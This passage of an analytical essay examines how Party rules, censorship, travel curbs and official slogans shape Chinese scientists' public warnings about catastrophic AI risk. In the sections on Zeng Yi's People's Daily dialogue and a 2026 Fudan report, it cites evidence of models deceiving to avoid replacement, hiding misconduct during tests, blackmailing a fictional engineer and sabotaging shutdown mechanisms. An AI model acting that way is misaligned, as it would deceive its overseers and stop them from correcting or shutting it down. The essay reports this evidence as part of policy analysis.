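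The rules constrain what a scientist recommends more than how severe a danger the scientist describes. An extinction warning on its own does not fit any of these offences well, and Zeng Yi's warnings do not contradict any central policy. A demand that China stop training its most advanced models would be much riskier, because it would challenge the national plan to lead the world in AI.

The regulations also bind only Party members. Professors don't have to be members, so the regulations may cover only some of the eight speakers. Article 88 gives critics some protection, since officials can be punished for suppressing criticism or retaliating against a critic. But a professor who wanted to use that article would have to complain to the same Party organisation.

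### What a university or an academy can do

Professors outside the Party are still subject to discipline at work. The Beijing Institute of Technology's propaganda department (2024) compiled a study pack on discipline that contains the Party regulations, a law on sanctions for public officials, and separate punishment rules for staff of public institutions, which include state universities.

The Ministry of Education's (2018) guidance on professional misconduct, *教育部关于高校教师师德失范行为处理的指导意见*, sets out penalties for university teachers. The conduct norms it enforces forbid teachers to say anything, in class or elsewhere, that damages the authority of the Party's central leadership. For a minor breach, the university can criticise the teacher and block promotions, pay rises, prizes and applications for research projects for at least 24 months. It can also limit how many graduate students the teacher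 takes on. More serious breaches can lead to dismissal. The guidance makes the university's Party secretary and president jointly responsible for staff conduct, so both have a reason to avoid trouble.

For the head of an AI laboratory, two years without new grants or students would be a severe punishment, and people outside the university might never hear about it.

Employers can also control interviews. China's 2008 regulations require foreign journalists to get consent from the organisations and individuals they interview, which gives a university grounds to refuse on a professor's behalf.

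Academicians are also bound by a code of conduct, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences "quietly released" in August 2023 in its first revision in nine years, according to *Academicians told to stay in lane by new code* (Jiang, 2023). The code bans them from publicly expressing academic opinions unrelated to their field. Sixth Tone's *China's Top Science Body to Experts* reported that it also bars them from using their credentials to join unrelated social activities. Of the eight speakers, this matters most for Andrew Yao and Zhang Bo, who are academicians of that academy. Both can reasonably say that AI is their field, so if anything the code protects their position. Physicists and philosophers have been among the most outspoken people on AI risk in the West, but a physicist in the Chinese academy who spoke publicly about it could be in breach of the code.

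An awkward speech alone is not grounds for losing the title of academician. Under the charter adopted in 2014, the academy urges members to give up the title if they seriously breach scientific ethics or badly damage the academicians' reputation (quoted in Sun Zifa, China News Service, 2014). It revokes the title in the worst of these cases, and when a member harms the national interest and breaks the law. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China Urges Academicians to Observe Laws, Ethics* (2016) describes the same two levels.

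For comparison, Taiwan's national academy adopted a code in 2024 that begins with academic freedom. Academia Sinica (2024) asks only that members who state personal views under their title avoid implying that they speak for it. Expectations on the mainland are more mixed. In a joint pledge on the academy's website (2019), new members of the Chinese Academy of Engineering promised lasting loyalty to the Party and also to "dare to question and criticise" (敢于质疑和批判). They presumably saw no contradiction, because they meant scientific criticism.

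### Travel, and Concordia's visit to OpenAI

At the end of February 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. According to Timsina (2025), who summarised the report for Reuters in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, executives were to visit America and its allies only when absolutely necessary. Those who went had to report their plans beforehand and, on their return, tell the authorities what they had done and whom they had met. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* adds that the instructions, which were not an outright ban, had gone out in Shanghai, Beijing and Zhejiang province.

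The report relied on unnamed sources, and neither government immediately responded to Reuters, but its main points fit what followed. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported, again from unnamed sources, that key AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad. ThePrint's version of the story, *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), describes this as extending to private firms the restrictions that prominent university researchers had faced for years. The state was now choosing people by how important it thought they were to the country, not only by seniority or employer. Companies were also asking senior researchers to hand in their passports, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies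 Need an AI Talent Strategy* notes that rules in force since July 2026 restrict sending technical staff abroad.

The Journal's sources gave two reasons for the 2025 instructions: travellers might reveal confidential information, or a foreign government might detain them as bargaining chips, as Canada did with a Huawei executive at Washington's request in 2018. Neither reason concerns warnings about AI, but a researcher who knows that officials will ask about every meeting is likely to speak carefully in them. Private trips come with conditions too. In August 2026 a discipline bulletin from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Physics (2026) included an item on the penalties for changing the route or overstaying.

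In October 2026, after this tightening, a delegation from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) describes the trip, drawing on reporting by Politico. Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, and its head of international governance, Kwan Yee Ng, briefed OpenAI's staff on China's approach to AI safety. They also met technology companies in New York and Washington and attended an invitation-only conference in Berkeley. The talks covered possible international coordination to slow the development of increasingly powerful systems. Ng said that American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did.

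The earlier reports may still be right. Concordia does not build frontier models, so its staff have few commercial secrets to leak, and Beijing has less reason to fear their detention than that of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Similarly, Liang declined an invitation to the Paris summit in February 2025, while Fu Ying went and presented CnAISDA. Razdan (2026) reported in *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* that Chinese technology companies refused to meet visiting advisers to the US Congress in July 2026. Americans now find it harder to meet the companies that build the models, but people whose job is to talk about safety can still travel.

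Maxwell does not say whether Beijing approved Concordia's trip. If it did, officials were willing to let a Chinese organisation talk to Americans about a possible joint slowdown. If Concordia did not need approval, the travel rules leave room for groups outside the state system. The professors are less free to travel, but they can still speak to Americans by video, as Zeng and Xue did for Senator Sanders's panel.

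### What censors delete

Most Chinese people see scientists' warnings online, where platforms remove posts under government rules. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts downloaded posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services in the first half of 2011, before the censors could reach them, then checked repeatedly to see which had been removed. They collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics, from very sensitive to harmless, and analysed a random sample of about 127,000. Censors had removed roughly 13%.

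The three researchers next looked for sudden bursts of posting and identified the event behind each one. When the event involved protest or might bring crowds together, censors removed a large share of the posts, whether they attacked the government or supported it. Posts that harshly criticised leaders and policies were no more likely to disappear than posts that praised them. In 2014 the team published an experiment in which they wrote their own posts on 100 sites and found the same pattern.

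One of their cases resembles an AI scare more than a political protest. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, a rumour spread that iodised salt protected people from radiation, and shoppers in Zhejiang rushed to buy it. Censors removed many posts about the rumour, although it had nothing to do with the government. By that logic, censors would not delete a professor's lecture on extinction, but might if people began to panic or somebody used it to organise a protest outside a data centre.

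It's uncertain how well the finding applies to elite scientists in 2026. The data come from before Xi took power, and controls have tightened since. The study also measured deletion, so someone whose post stayed up might still have been denied a promotion because of it. Most of the writers were ordinary users, whereas a famous professor's post can reach millions of people and give them something to rally around. *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky, 2019) argued that much of the criticism left online was about policies on which the government had asked for comments.

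The case of Lao Dongyan, the Tsinghua law professor, fits neither account. She criticised the plan for online identification while it was open for public comment and did not call for protests, but her posts still disappeared. Her case suggests that an eminent person who objects to a specific state project has less room than the 2011 data imply. The AI scientists seldom make that kind of objection, so their warnings will probably stay online, as the 2013 result predicts.

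### No known punishments

No Chinese scientist is publicly known to have been punished for warning about catastrophic AI risk. Zeng's chair at Renmin and Xi's letter to Yao suggest that neither man's career has suffered.

This record makes it unlikely that the authorities treat such warnings as a serious offence. Serious punishments of well-known academics tend to become public. After the law professor Xu Zhangrun criticised Xi's rule, Tsinghua, where several of the speakers work, suspended him in 2019 and dismissed him in 2020. Newspapers around the world covered both events. If Tsinghua had suspended or dismissed Yao, people would know.

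Mild punishments are harder for outsiders to detect. Article 44 of the disciplinary regulations requires the Party to announce a penalty to the offender's Party branch within a month and put it in the person's file, but it doesn't require the Party to tell the public. Article 5 says that criticism and warning talks should be routine, and that light penalties and reassignments should make up most cases. A private warning from a dean or an unexplained grant rejection would leave almost no trace.

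Suppose that Chinese scientists have given 100 public warnings, an invented figure, and that outsiders know of no case in which one was punished. If outsiders would have noticed any punishment, the true rate is probably below about 3%. If they notice only one punishment in five, the rate could be as high as about 15%.

Self-censorship, holding back or softening a view for fear of consequences without being ordered to, is even harder to measure. Scientists decide not to give the warnings most likely to bring punishment, so those warnings are never counted. Logogram writes that "savvy actors" generally don't voice beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines. Zero punishments could therefore mean that the limits are generous or that everybody knows where they are. The subjects that scientists avoid are a better guide to which explanation is right.

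### Where the leadership has not decided

As Logogram argues, experts can speak most freely on questions the top leadership has not settled. In 2021, when few officials had said anything about artificial general intelligence, Huang Tiejun and six colleagues could publish a paper on how such a system might escape control.

By 2026 the leadership had settled that China will develop AI quickly and that humans must keep control of it. That has probably made it safer to describe the danger, since a professor who does so can quote Xi. It has also made it harder to argue that the two goals conflict. Many practical questions are still open, such as which capabilities should trigger a halt, who should test models, and what China should ask for in return for accepting a limit. An expert can disagree with colleagues, and even with a ministry, on these questions at little risk. Officials need that kind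 of advice and usually want it before they decide.

The China Media Project, a research group, is more pessimistic. In July 2025 its researcher Alex Colville argued that the Party wants AI to strengthen the country and serve the Party's political goals, and that these long-term aims place "serious constraints" on companies and individual scientists. Colville's main evidence is a set of *anquan* standards that the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, released in March 2025. They require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. They also list 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a safety pledge in December 2024 helped write the standards, as did two scientists who had co-written a paper on international AI safety with Western researchers.

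This is good evidence about companies, which can't legally launch a model in China until it passes the regulator's standards. It is weaker evidence about scientists, because Colville does not name one who tried to give a warning and could not. The two scientists who worked on both documents show that the same experts can study catastrophic risk and help build the censorship system. They may have been happy to do both, or they may have reluctantly helped with censorship to gain influence over the work on catastrophic risk. Either way, work on political content takes up time and money that could have gone to other risks, and this may limit safety research more than any speech rule does.

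### How the room closed for COVID-19 research

Scientists can quickly lose room to speak when a subject becomes politically sensitive. In the first weeks of 2020, Chinese scientists published freely on the new coronavirus, including its possible origin. By March, Beijing and Washington were bitterly disputing where the virus came from.

Nectar Gan, Caitlin Hu and Ivan Watson of CNN (2020), in *Beijing tightens grip over coronavirus research, amid US-China row on virus origin*, found notices of a new policy on the websites of two Chinese universities, which soon removed them. The policy followed a 25 March meeting of the State Council's task force on the epidemic. Before going to a journal, a paper on the virus's origin now had to pass review by the university's academic committee, then a department of the Education Ministry, and finally the task force. Papers on other aspects of COVID-19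 needed only the university's approval. A ministry staff member confirmed the notice to CNN and said it was an internal document.

Dake Kang, Maria Cheng and Sam McNeil of the Associated Press obtained an earlier order, from the start of March, for *China clamps down in hidden hunt for coronavirus origins* (2020). The order put the publication of COVID-19 research under central coordination, gave propaganda teams a part in guiding it, and threatened to hold people accountable if they published without permission and caused serious social harm.

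Between January and March, the origin of the virus had become a matter of national blame, though the scientists' expertise and the importance of the question had not changed. The restriction was also narrow. Only papers on the origin had to go to the State Council, and work on vaccines and treatment continued.

Warnings about AI do not currently carry that kind of blame. They concern a possible future event for which nobody is yet responsible, and many of the best-known examples of misbehaving models are American. If a Chinese model caused a disaster and foreign governments asked how, the subject would become more like the origin of COVID-19. Chinese scientists could then probably still discuss loss of control in general, but would need permission to publish on that incident. The COVID-19 case also gives outsiders some reason to doubt that secret restrictions already exist. An order that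 reaches hundreds of universities is hard to hide, and journalists found the COVID-19 order within weeks. No comparable order on AI risk has come to light.

### Fang Shimin's claim

Fang Shimin, a science writer who made his name in China by exposing academic fraud, now lives in the United States. On 4 October 2026 he published an essay, *中国人工智能大跃进的智障逻辑* (roughly, "The moronic logic of China's AI Great Leap Forward"), in which he described the American debate over whether AI could wipe out humanity. He wrote that such a discussion would not arise in China and that the authorities could not possibly allow it.

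Taken literally, both halves are wrong, as Zeng's headline in Guancha and his dialogue in People's Daily earlier that year show.

Fang's own evidence is about enthusiasm for AI. He describes a conference at Tsinghua where a vice dean from Peking University predicted that China would certainly overtake America in AI within three to five years, citing central leadership as one reason. Fang attributes the excitement to money and patriotism. Those motives could explain why few people want to debate the dangers, but they aren't evidence that anyone forbids the debate.

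Some researchers have publicly questioned that enthusiasm. In the Taipei Times in 2025, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke cited medical researchers linked to Tsinghua who asked whether hospitals were adopting DeepSeek "too fast, too soon". Another Tsinghua team had found that a celebrated method for training reasoning models was less powerful than people believed. These researchers were questioning hype, not warning of catastrophe, so they only partly answer Fang. Thorbecke also thought that the more Xi promotes AI, the less willing people become to question it in public.

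Fang's claim is much easier to defend if it is limited to public campaigns against government policy. The American debate he describes includes insiders who call for slower development, politicians who want to restrain the industry, and a governor who wants an off switch. People there attack their own government's policy and try to win votes by doing so. In China, a scientist can say that AI may end humanity and ask the state to act, but nobody of comparable standing has publicly campaigned for China to give up its race with America. The rules on "improper discussion" would make such a campaign dangerous for any Party member.

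## How warnings are fitted to the "development and security" formula

A scientist who wants to describe a frightening future without seeming to oppose national policy can borrow the leadership's words. The most useful phrase is 统筹发展和安全, "coordinate development and security", Xi Jinping's formula for pursuing both goals together. Several Chinese writers on catastrophic AI risk have put it next to their strongest claims. Outsiders then have to work out which parts of a text are the writer's own argument and which are standard phrasing.

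### Where the formula came from

Deng Xiaoping declared in 1992 that "development is the fixed principle", and for the next three decades officials treated economic growth as their main job. Xi introduced the "development and security" formula at a foreign affairs conference in 2014. According to *A Deep Study in Implementing Xi Jinping Thought on Socialism*, the American Center for Strategic Translation's annotated translation of a Party essay, the phrase spread slowly and for several years appeared only in security documents or the security sections of broader ones. Economic planners left it out of the 2016 five-year plan and still called development the "first priority". Xi himself sometimes returned to the older slogans. The Party's Central Committee endorsed the formula in October 2020, and the 2021 five-year plan gave it its own section. Minxin Pei's *Same Strategy, But Different Emphasis*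 (2025) finds that the Party's proposal for the next plan continues the same security-centred strategy.

The Center's editors think the formula's slow spread may show the limits of Xi's power in his first term, because officials in Leninist systems often fight over policy by fighting over slogans. If so, an official who used the formula in 2016 was taking a side. By 2026 it was standard language, so a scientist who repeats it reveals very little.

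Chen Wenqing, then head of the Ministry of State Security, wrote the translated essay, which People's Daily ran on 31 December 2020. He compares development and security to the two wheels of a cart or the two wings of a bird, and says neither may be neglected. Earlier that month, Xi had told the Politburo to treat the two as equally important and to seek a "dynamic balance". His speech is available in English as *Pursue a Holistic Approach to National Security* (2023).

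Someone who uses the formula therefore accepts that China needs both goals and that each supports the other, so they cannot consistently argue that growth justifies any risk or that safety requires China to give up on AI. A temporary slowdown is easy to defend, because a "dynamic" balance can shift towards security for a while. A ban on superintelligence alone is less clearly compatible with the formula. Its supporters could say that China would keep developing every other kind of AI, but its opponents could reply that a ban with no end date abandons the goal of development.

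The formula doesn't specify how much development China should give up for a given gain in security, so two experts who disagree completely about AI policy can both quote it. Even Chen calls development the Party's "top priority" in the same essay in which he denies that either goal can come first.

"Security" in this formula also covers more than the safety of machines. In the same speech, Xi gave the highest priority to political security, meaning the security of state power and the political system. A scientist who applies the formula to superintelligence is therefore relying on the authority of a doctrine that the Party developed mainly for other threats. But the Chinese government has itself applied the formula to AI, asking all countries in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 to give equal weight to development and security (坚持发展和安全并重).

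### Bottom-line thinking

The formula's companion phrase is 底线思维, "bottom-line thinking". *Preparing for Worst-Case Scenarios* (2021), a bilingual glossary entry from Xi'an International Studies University, defines it as preparing for the worst while trying for the best possible result. In January 2019 Xi opened a seminar on the subject for provincial and ministerial leaders. According to the official summary, *Improve Prevention and Control Capabilities, Focus on Preventing and Resolving Major Risks*, translated by the Washington think tank CSIS, he called risk prevention a political responsibility of officials at every level. He also asked for an early-warning system for science and technology, and named artificial intelligence first in a list of fields that needed attention and legislation. In May 2023 he went further and told the National Security Commission to practise "worst-case scenario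 thinking" as well, according to The Week's *Xi Jinping tells national security team to prepare for 'worst-case scenario'*.

The formula calls for balance, while bottom-line thinking means that officials should imagine the worst outcome and plan for it, even if it is unlikely. This appears to leave room for warnings from people who study catastrophes. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (roughly, "From second-order control to fourth-order avoidance"), Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, starts from bottom-line thinking, arrives at the possibility of an AI "Chernobyl accident", and proposes safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems.

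But the Party decides what the bottom lines are. A theorist writing in the Party School's newspaper, Study Times, listed five, according to a summary by CCAS. The first is that nobody may challenge the Party's hold on power, and the others concern financial stability, control of key technologies, the environment and core national interests. China Policy's *baseline thinking*, which uses another translation of the phrase, describes officials applying it to everything from poverty relief to an explosion at a chemical factory. It also gives the example of people who raised the alarm about a new virus in Wuhan. They were imagining a worst case in the public interest, but they ran a severe political risk because the Party's bottom line was not the same as the public's. The phrase probably best protects warnings about dangers that the leadership already recognises.

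### What Zeng told People's Daily

Both phrases appear in the dialogue between Zeng Yi and the commentator Peng Fei that People's Daily published on page 7 on 9 January 2026. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, reposted the full text. Peng asks four questions, and most of Zeng's answers are about technology rather than politics.

Zeng says that mainstream language models have used deception to protect themselves when they faced replacement, and that models deliberately hide their misconduct when they notice they are being tested. If today's systems do this, he reasons, superintelligence should worry people more. He identifies the core risks as loss of control and alignment failure, in which an AI's goals do not match human values. A superintelligence's abilities could turn even a small mismatch into a catastrophe. It would also learn bad behaviour from the many examples people have left on the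 internet.

Zeng's most technical claim is that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training a model to give answers that people rate highly, will very likely fail for superintelligence. He thinks researchers urgently need a new approach, and he hopes for a machine that develops moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself. This is speculative, and he offers no evidence that anyone could build such a machine.

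Zeng also wants safety to be the "first principle" of developing superintelligence, and says developers must not weaken safeguards even if those safeguards might reduce a model's abilities. He goes beyond the official formula, which treats development and security as equal goals, by putting safety first when it conflicts with capability.

Zeng's official phrases are easy to pick out. He calls for bottom-line thinking "at all times", and for preparing before it rains (未雨绸缪), an old idiom that Xi had used twice in the 2019 speech. Near the end he praises China's idea of a "community with a shared future for mankind", its emphasis on coordinating development and security, and its Global AI Governance Initiative. The argument about superintelligence would still make sense without these phrases, because none of the technical claims depends on them.

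In the next sentence, the last in the dialogue, Zeng says it would be better to slow down slightly and make the foundations of safety solid than to chase quick results and lead humanity into a danger from which it cannot recover. Because this call comes straight after the formula, it sounds like an application of it. Anyone who objected would seem to be objecting to the security half of Xi's policy.

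The sentence also has no grammatical subject, which is normal in Chinese, so Zeng never says who should slow down. Peng has just complained that some developed countries have pressed the accelerator "to the floor", and Zeng has replied that developed countries with advanced technology have a special duty to avoid reckless development, so a reader can easily conclude that the Americans should slow down. But the wording also covers China, and a Chinese official who already worries about superintelligence could read it as applying to both countries.

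In People's Daily, Zeng does not mention human extinction, only "catastrophic consequences" and a danger without recovery. He had spoken of extinction at the Security Council in 2023 and did so again at the World Peace Forum six months after this dialogue. Either he or the newspaper's editors may have preferred the milder terms.

### What China Daily left out

On 12 February 2026 the English-language China Daily published excerpts online as *Superintelligence development*, with the subtitle "Better slow than sorry". The editors removed Peng's questions, joined Zeng's answers into continuous prose and also changed the content.

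| In People's Daily | In China Daily |
|---|---|
| Models deceive to avoid replacement and hide misconduct during tests | Absent |
| The core risks are alignment failure and loss of control | Absent, but small deviations in goals can still lead to catastrophe |
| Developers and regulators must practise bottom-line thinking | Absent |
| Training on human feedback will very likely fail for superintelligence | Present |
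| "Developed countries" with advanced technology have a greater responsibility | "Countries with advanced AI technologies" have it |
| China stresses coordinating development and security | Present, with *anquan* as "safety" |
| Better to slow down slightly | Present, and echoed in the headline |

The most important omission from the English version is the evidence of deception. In People's Daily, Zeng argues from what models already do to something worse that a stronger model might do. The English version keeps only his uncertainty about whether superintelligence will be kind or malevolent, which sounds much more like science fiction. The cut may have been for length. Political sensitivity is a less likely reason, since the full passage had already appeared in the Party's main newspaper, and an editor who wanted to tone down the warning would hardly have put "better slow than sorry" in the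 headline.

Of the official phrases, the editors dropped "bottom-line thinking", an instruction to Chinese officials, but kept the shared-future slogans and the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China promotes abroad. That looks like ordinary editing for a foreign audience. The formula is also harder to recognize in English. "Emphasizing the coordination of development and safety" could be any sensible person's opinion, and a reader who does not know the Chinese phrase would have no reason to suspect Zeng was quoting Xi.

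The change to the phrase "developed countries" has a larger political effect. China calls itself a developing country, so the Chinese sentence places the special responsibility on others, whereas "countries with advanced AI technologies" naturally includes China. If the editors meant to include China, they were willing to let foreigners think that Beijing accepted some of the responsibility. But they may just as well have wanted to avoid lecturing their readers or to shorten a clumsy phrase.

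An editor's note says that the views "don't necessarily represent those of China Daily". This appears to be a standard disclaimer, so it is not good evidence of official distance from Zeng. A month later, the newspaper used the same words to introduce an interview about the "smart economy" with Li Meng, a former vice-minister of science and technology, in China Daily's *Humans must retain control of AI's development* (2026).

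Macau Post Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) then reprinted the shortened version on 24 February with the same note. One set of editors had made the cuts in both, though an English reader who saw them might count them as two separate sources.

### A prohibition becomes a postponement

Peng begins the dialogue with an international statement from October 2025, which he describes as a call to postpone (暂缓) the development of superintelligence. China Daily's editors describe it as a call for a temporary "prohibition" (quotation marks in the original). The statement itself, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, is stronger than either description. Its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both strong public support for the work and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable.

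The statement does not contain the word "temporary" or give an end date. The prohibition would end if both conditions were met, so it could be called temporary, but the conditions might never be met. One signatory wrote on the news site Stuff that the statement was not a call for a temporary pause like the one made in 2023.

The Chinese and English descriptions also differ on how much support the statement has. Peng says a large number of scientists and well-known figures from politics and business around the world support it, while the China Daily note mentions "some scientists". Peng therefore weakens the demand but conveys how broad its support is. China Daily keeps the word "prohibition" but plays down both the demand's force and its support.

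Postponement fits the development-and-security formula much better than prohibition, since a country that postpones a technology still intends to develop it. Peng and the China Daily editors, not Zeng, softened the statement's terms, which Zeng's answers in the dialogue do not describe. But Zeng had done something similar in a June 2023 essay for Global Times, which his institute, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, reposted as *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023). He wrote that the letter calling for a six-month pause was "not aimed at impeding the development of AI" but was a search for a path to AI's "steady and healthy development".

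That is a generous account of a letter that asked laboratories to stop training their largest models. Zeng used the words "steady and healthy development" four times in the essay, so he was already presenting safety as serving development, though he did not use Xi's formula. He also wrote openly about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) and compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

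### Extinction and an ordinary remedy

Yao Xu and Zhang Ao (2024), two policy researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, used the formula in another way. In *Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, they trace the risk from its supposed origin to its final stage. They write that the risk depends on somebody building artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and that obstacles to this remain. They also write that mismatched goals are already causing trouble with algorithms and employment. In their summary, the final stage "is thought" to lead possibly to human extinction. They do not say who thinks so, which lets them report the idea without fully endorsing it.

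Their remedy begins with coordinating AI's development and security, followed by better governance, technical safeguards, international cooperation and a narrower gap between rich and poor countries. These are oddly ordinary measures for a threat to the species, and the formula leaves out which systems should be stopped and who should stop them. In Zeng's dialogue the formula comes just before a recommendation to slow down, while in the Fudan abstract it largely takes the place of a recommendation.

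Two years later, Yao Xu led a team including Zhang on a much more specific report, *全球人工智能治理趋势* ("Trends in global AI governance"), which Fudan released for the World AI Conference of July 2026. It cites tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in 84% of scenarios when it faced shutdown, and OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79% of runs. Nobody had explicitly told the models to cooperate with the shutdown. The team concludes that current alignment methods may produce only superficial obedience. Fudan published the same kind of evidence that China Daily had left out five months earlier, so the subject was evidently not off limits.

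The report still speaks generally of giving equal weight to development and security, but it also uses official vocabulary to make specific proposals. Under "bottom-line governance" (底线治理), the team proposes that countries agree on intolerable risks, such as systemic loss of control over highly autonomous AI, and set red lines against them. For less sensitive uses, it recommends flexible rules that leave room for innovation. It also warns that governments may act too late if they cannot tell when general intelligence has arrived, and may lose the technology's benefits if excessive fear leads them to act too drastically.

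That second warning shows how the formula can influence content as well as style. A writer who takes the formula seriously has to pair each danger of AI with a danger of controlling AI too much. This pairing is reasonable for many everyday uses of AI but less convincing for extinction, because a country can recover from a few years of slower growth.

### Who gets to define the risk

Dong Ting, an associate research fellow at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, rejects the assumption that everyone is discussing the same danger. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, a China Daily article from September 2025, Dong (2025) asks why the threat of human extinction, if it is so serious, does not unite scientists and policymakers from different countries. They express grave concern and sign declarations, then go back to competing.

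Dong argues that defining AI risk has become a form of competition. The blast and radiation from nuclear weapons can be measured, but nobody can prove which AI risk is the greatest, so governments and companies promote definitions that suit them. Americans talk about existential risk from "frontier models", which presents their companies as both the source of the danger and indispensable to controlling it. Europeans talk about ethics and trustworthy AI, where they can build on their experience of regulating data. China calls AI safety a "global public good", a message that challenges Western dominance. Dong does not expect a single worldwide framework and would rather let different systems of governance compete and learn from one another.

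Dong's account explains well why governments emphasise different dangers, and Dong candidly applies it to China. It is much less useful for judging which of the dangers are real. The evidence on deceptive models is not wrong just because it comes from the United States, and Dong accepts that technical research and practical safeguards remain essential whoever defines the risk.

The article also makes it harder to argue that Zeng is delivering a national message. In Dong's account, existential risk is the American theme, yet Zeng has made it his main subject. A Chinese spokesman would more naturally have talked about public goods and fair access for developing countries, as China's ambassador did at the Security Council. Zeng could still be delivering a national message, since a slowdown that starts with the leading American companies would help China catch up. But Dong also points out that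 professional communities promote risks that raise their own importance, and a computer scientist in any country has that motive to warn about superintelligence.

### Protection, persuasion or agreement

The official phrases might be there to protect the speaker, to persuade officials, or because the speaker agrees with them.

The formula looks most like political protection at the end of the People's Daily dialogue. Zeng's most politically delicate proposal is to slow down, and it comes directly after Xi's formula and two of China's diplomatic slogans. But if experts needed the formula for protection, it should appear wherever they write about existential risk in official media, and it is missing from both Zeng's 2023 essay and Dong's article. Both were in English, though, and writers may need more protection in the Party's main Chinese newspaper. An editor at People's Daily could also have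 added the phrases, in which case they are evidence of the newspaper's habits rather than Zeng's fears.

Persuasion better explains the sentence about bottom-line thinking. Zeng introduces it with "therefore" after describing alignment failure and loss of control, then says that governance must stop merely reacting to events. Officials have known since 2019 that Xi holds them responsible for preventing major risks, and Zeng is telling them that superintelligence is one of those risks. A policy entrepreneur would do that, though one with a specific plan would presumably also have named a ministry or a regulation. Zeng asks only for an international body with the power to act.

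Party economists have had a similar experience. Reformers wanted less pollution, less inequality and more innovation well before Xi tied these goals to national security. A 2022 Party manual then justified all of them as security measures. *Uphold the Integration of Development and Security*, the Center for Strategic Translation's translation of one chapter, could not determine, even with the whole chapter to work from, whether these were the real reasons or whether talk of danger was the easiest way to get a reluctant bureaucracy to act.

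Sincere agreement with the formula is a more plausible explanation for such warnings than sceptics usually allow. In 2023 Zeng was describing safety as good for development, and he has since told Guangming Online that safety measures need not make a model less capable. Many Western engineers believe the same. But Zeng would keep the safeguards even if they did make a model less capable, so his agreement with the formula has a limit. Most likely, he believes the two goals are mostly compatible, cares more about safety when they conflict, and uses official language to make that preference easier to accept.

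Different wording would make the motives easier to separate.

| Wording to look for | Explanation it would favour |
|---|---|
| The speaker uses the formula only beside delicate proposals, and drops it in unedited talks or abroad | Protection |
| The speaker gives the formula as the reason why a named Chinese body should take a specific step | Persuasion of officials |
| The speaker uses it in both directions, against needless restrictions as well as reckless development | Sincere agreement |

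Yao Xu's 2026 report comes closest to the last of these, since his team criticises excessive regulation as well as delay, although a cautious writer might also include such criticism for protection. Weng's paper fits persuasion best, because bottom-line thinking is its starting point and the proposed thresholds and backup systems follow from it. For Zeng, it would be most useful to compare the printed dialogue with a recording of the conversation, if one was made. If he said "coordinate development and security" aloud, the phrase was at least his own choice. If the recording contained only his call to slow down, someone at the newspaper added the phrase to balance it.

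## What it shows when official media print or reject warnings

Editors at official media choose a warning's wording, where it appears and what kind of article it appears in. Foreign analysts have long treated those choices as clues to how much official approval a text has. An article in People's Daily can be anything from a statement of the leadership's position to an interview with a professor, and the scientists' warnings have mostly appeared in the less authoritative kinds of article.

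### How analysts rank an article

The ranking is a convention among analysts rather than a rule that the Party publishes, and they disagree about the middle of it. A common version runs from the most authoritative type of text to the least:

| Type of text | Who stands behind it | What an outsider can learn about policy |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's speech | The leader, after officials have cleared the text | The policy itself, in words that other officials will repeat |
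| Unsigned editorial | The outlet, on behalf of the leaders who control it | The leadership's position on a major event |
| Commentator article | The outlet's opinion staff | How officials want people to understand current policy |
| Commentary under a collective pen name | A writing group in the outlet or a ministry | Which arguments an official body favours |
| Article signed by an official | The official, and usually the official's organisation | What that organisation wants |
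| Article signed by a scholar | The scholar | Which opinions editors find acceptable |
| Interview | The interviewee, though a journalist picks the questions | Which experts and subjects editors find acceptable |
| Reprint | The editor who copied it | Little, except that the editor expected no trouble |

People's Daily and Qiushi belong to the Party's Central Committee, so an article in either has more authority than the same article in China Daily or Global Times. A publication's website usually has less authority than its printed edition.

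Some analysts also consider which page an article appears on. Tracking People's Daily's *Miao Wei Outlines China's Vision for AI Development & Governance* (2026), an issue of a newsletter that reviews the newspaper daily, notes that on 11 March the front page covered the funeral of the Party elder Song Ping, while the foreign minister's telephone calls were on page 3. But the page can simply reflect an article's subject. Xue Lan's August 2026 article for People's Daily ran on page 9 because that was the theory page.

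July 2026 is a good example of how an official line is passed down to lower ranks. Two commentaries published under pen names prepared readers for Xi's speech to the World AI Conference on 17 July. Huan Yu Ping (2026), whose name sounds like "commentary on the world" in Chinese, called for cooperation on AI governance and an end to zero-sum thinking in People's Daily on 14 July. A day later, Qiushi posted Wen Ping's *让技术永远成为人的工具* (2026) ("Let technology always remain a human tool").

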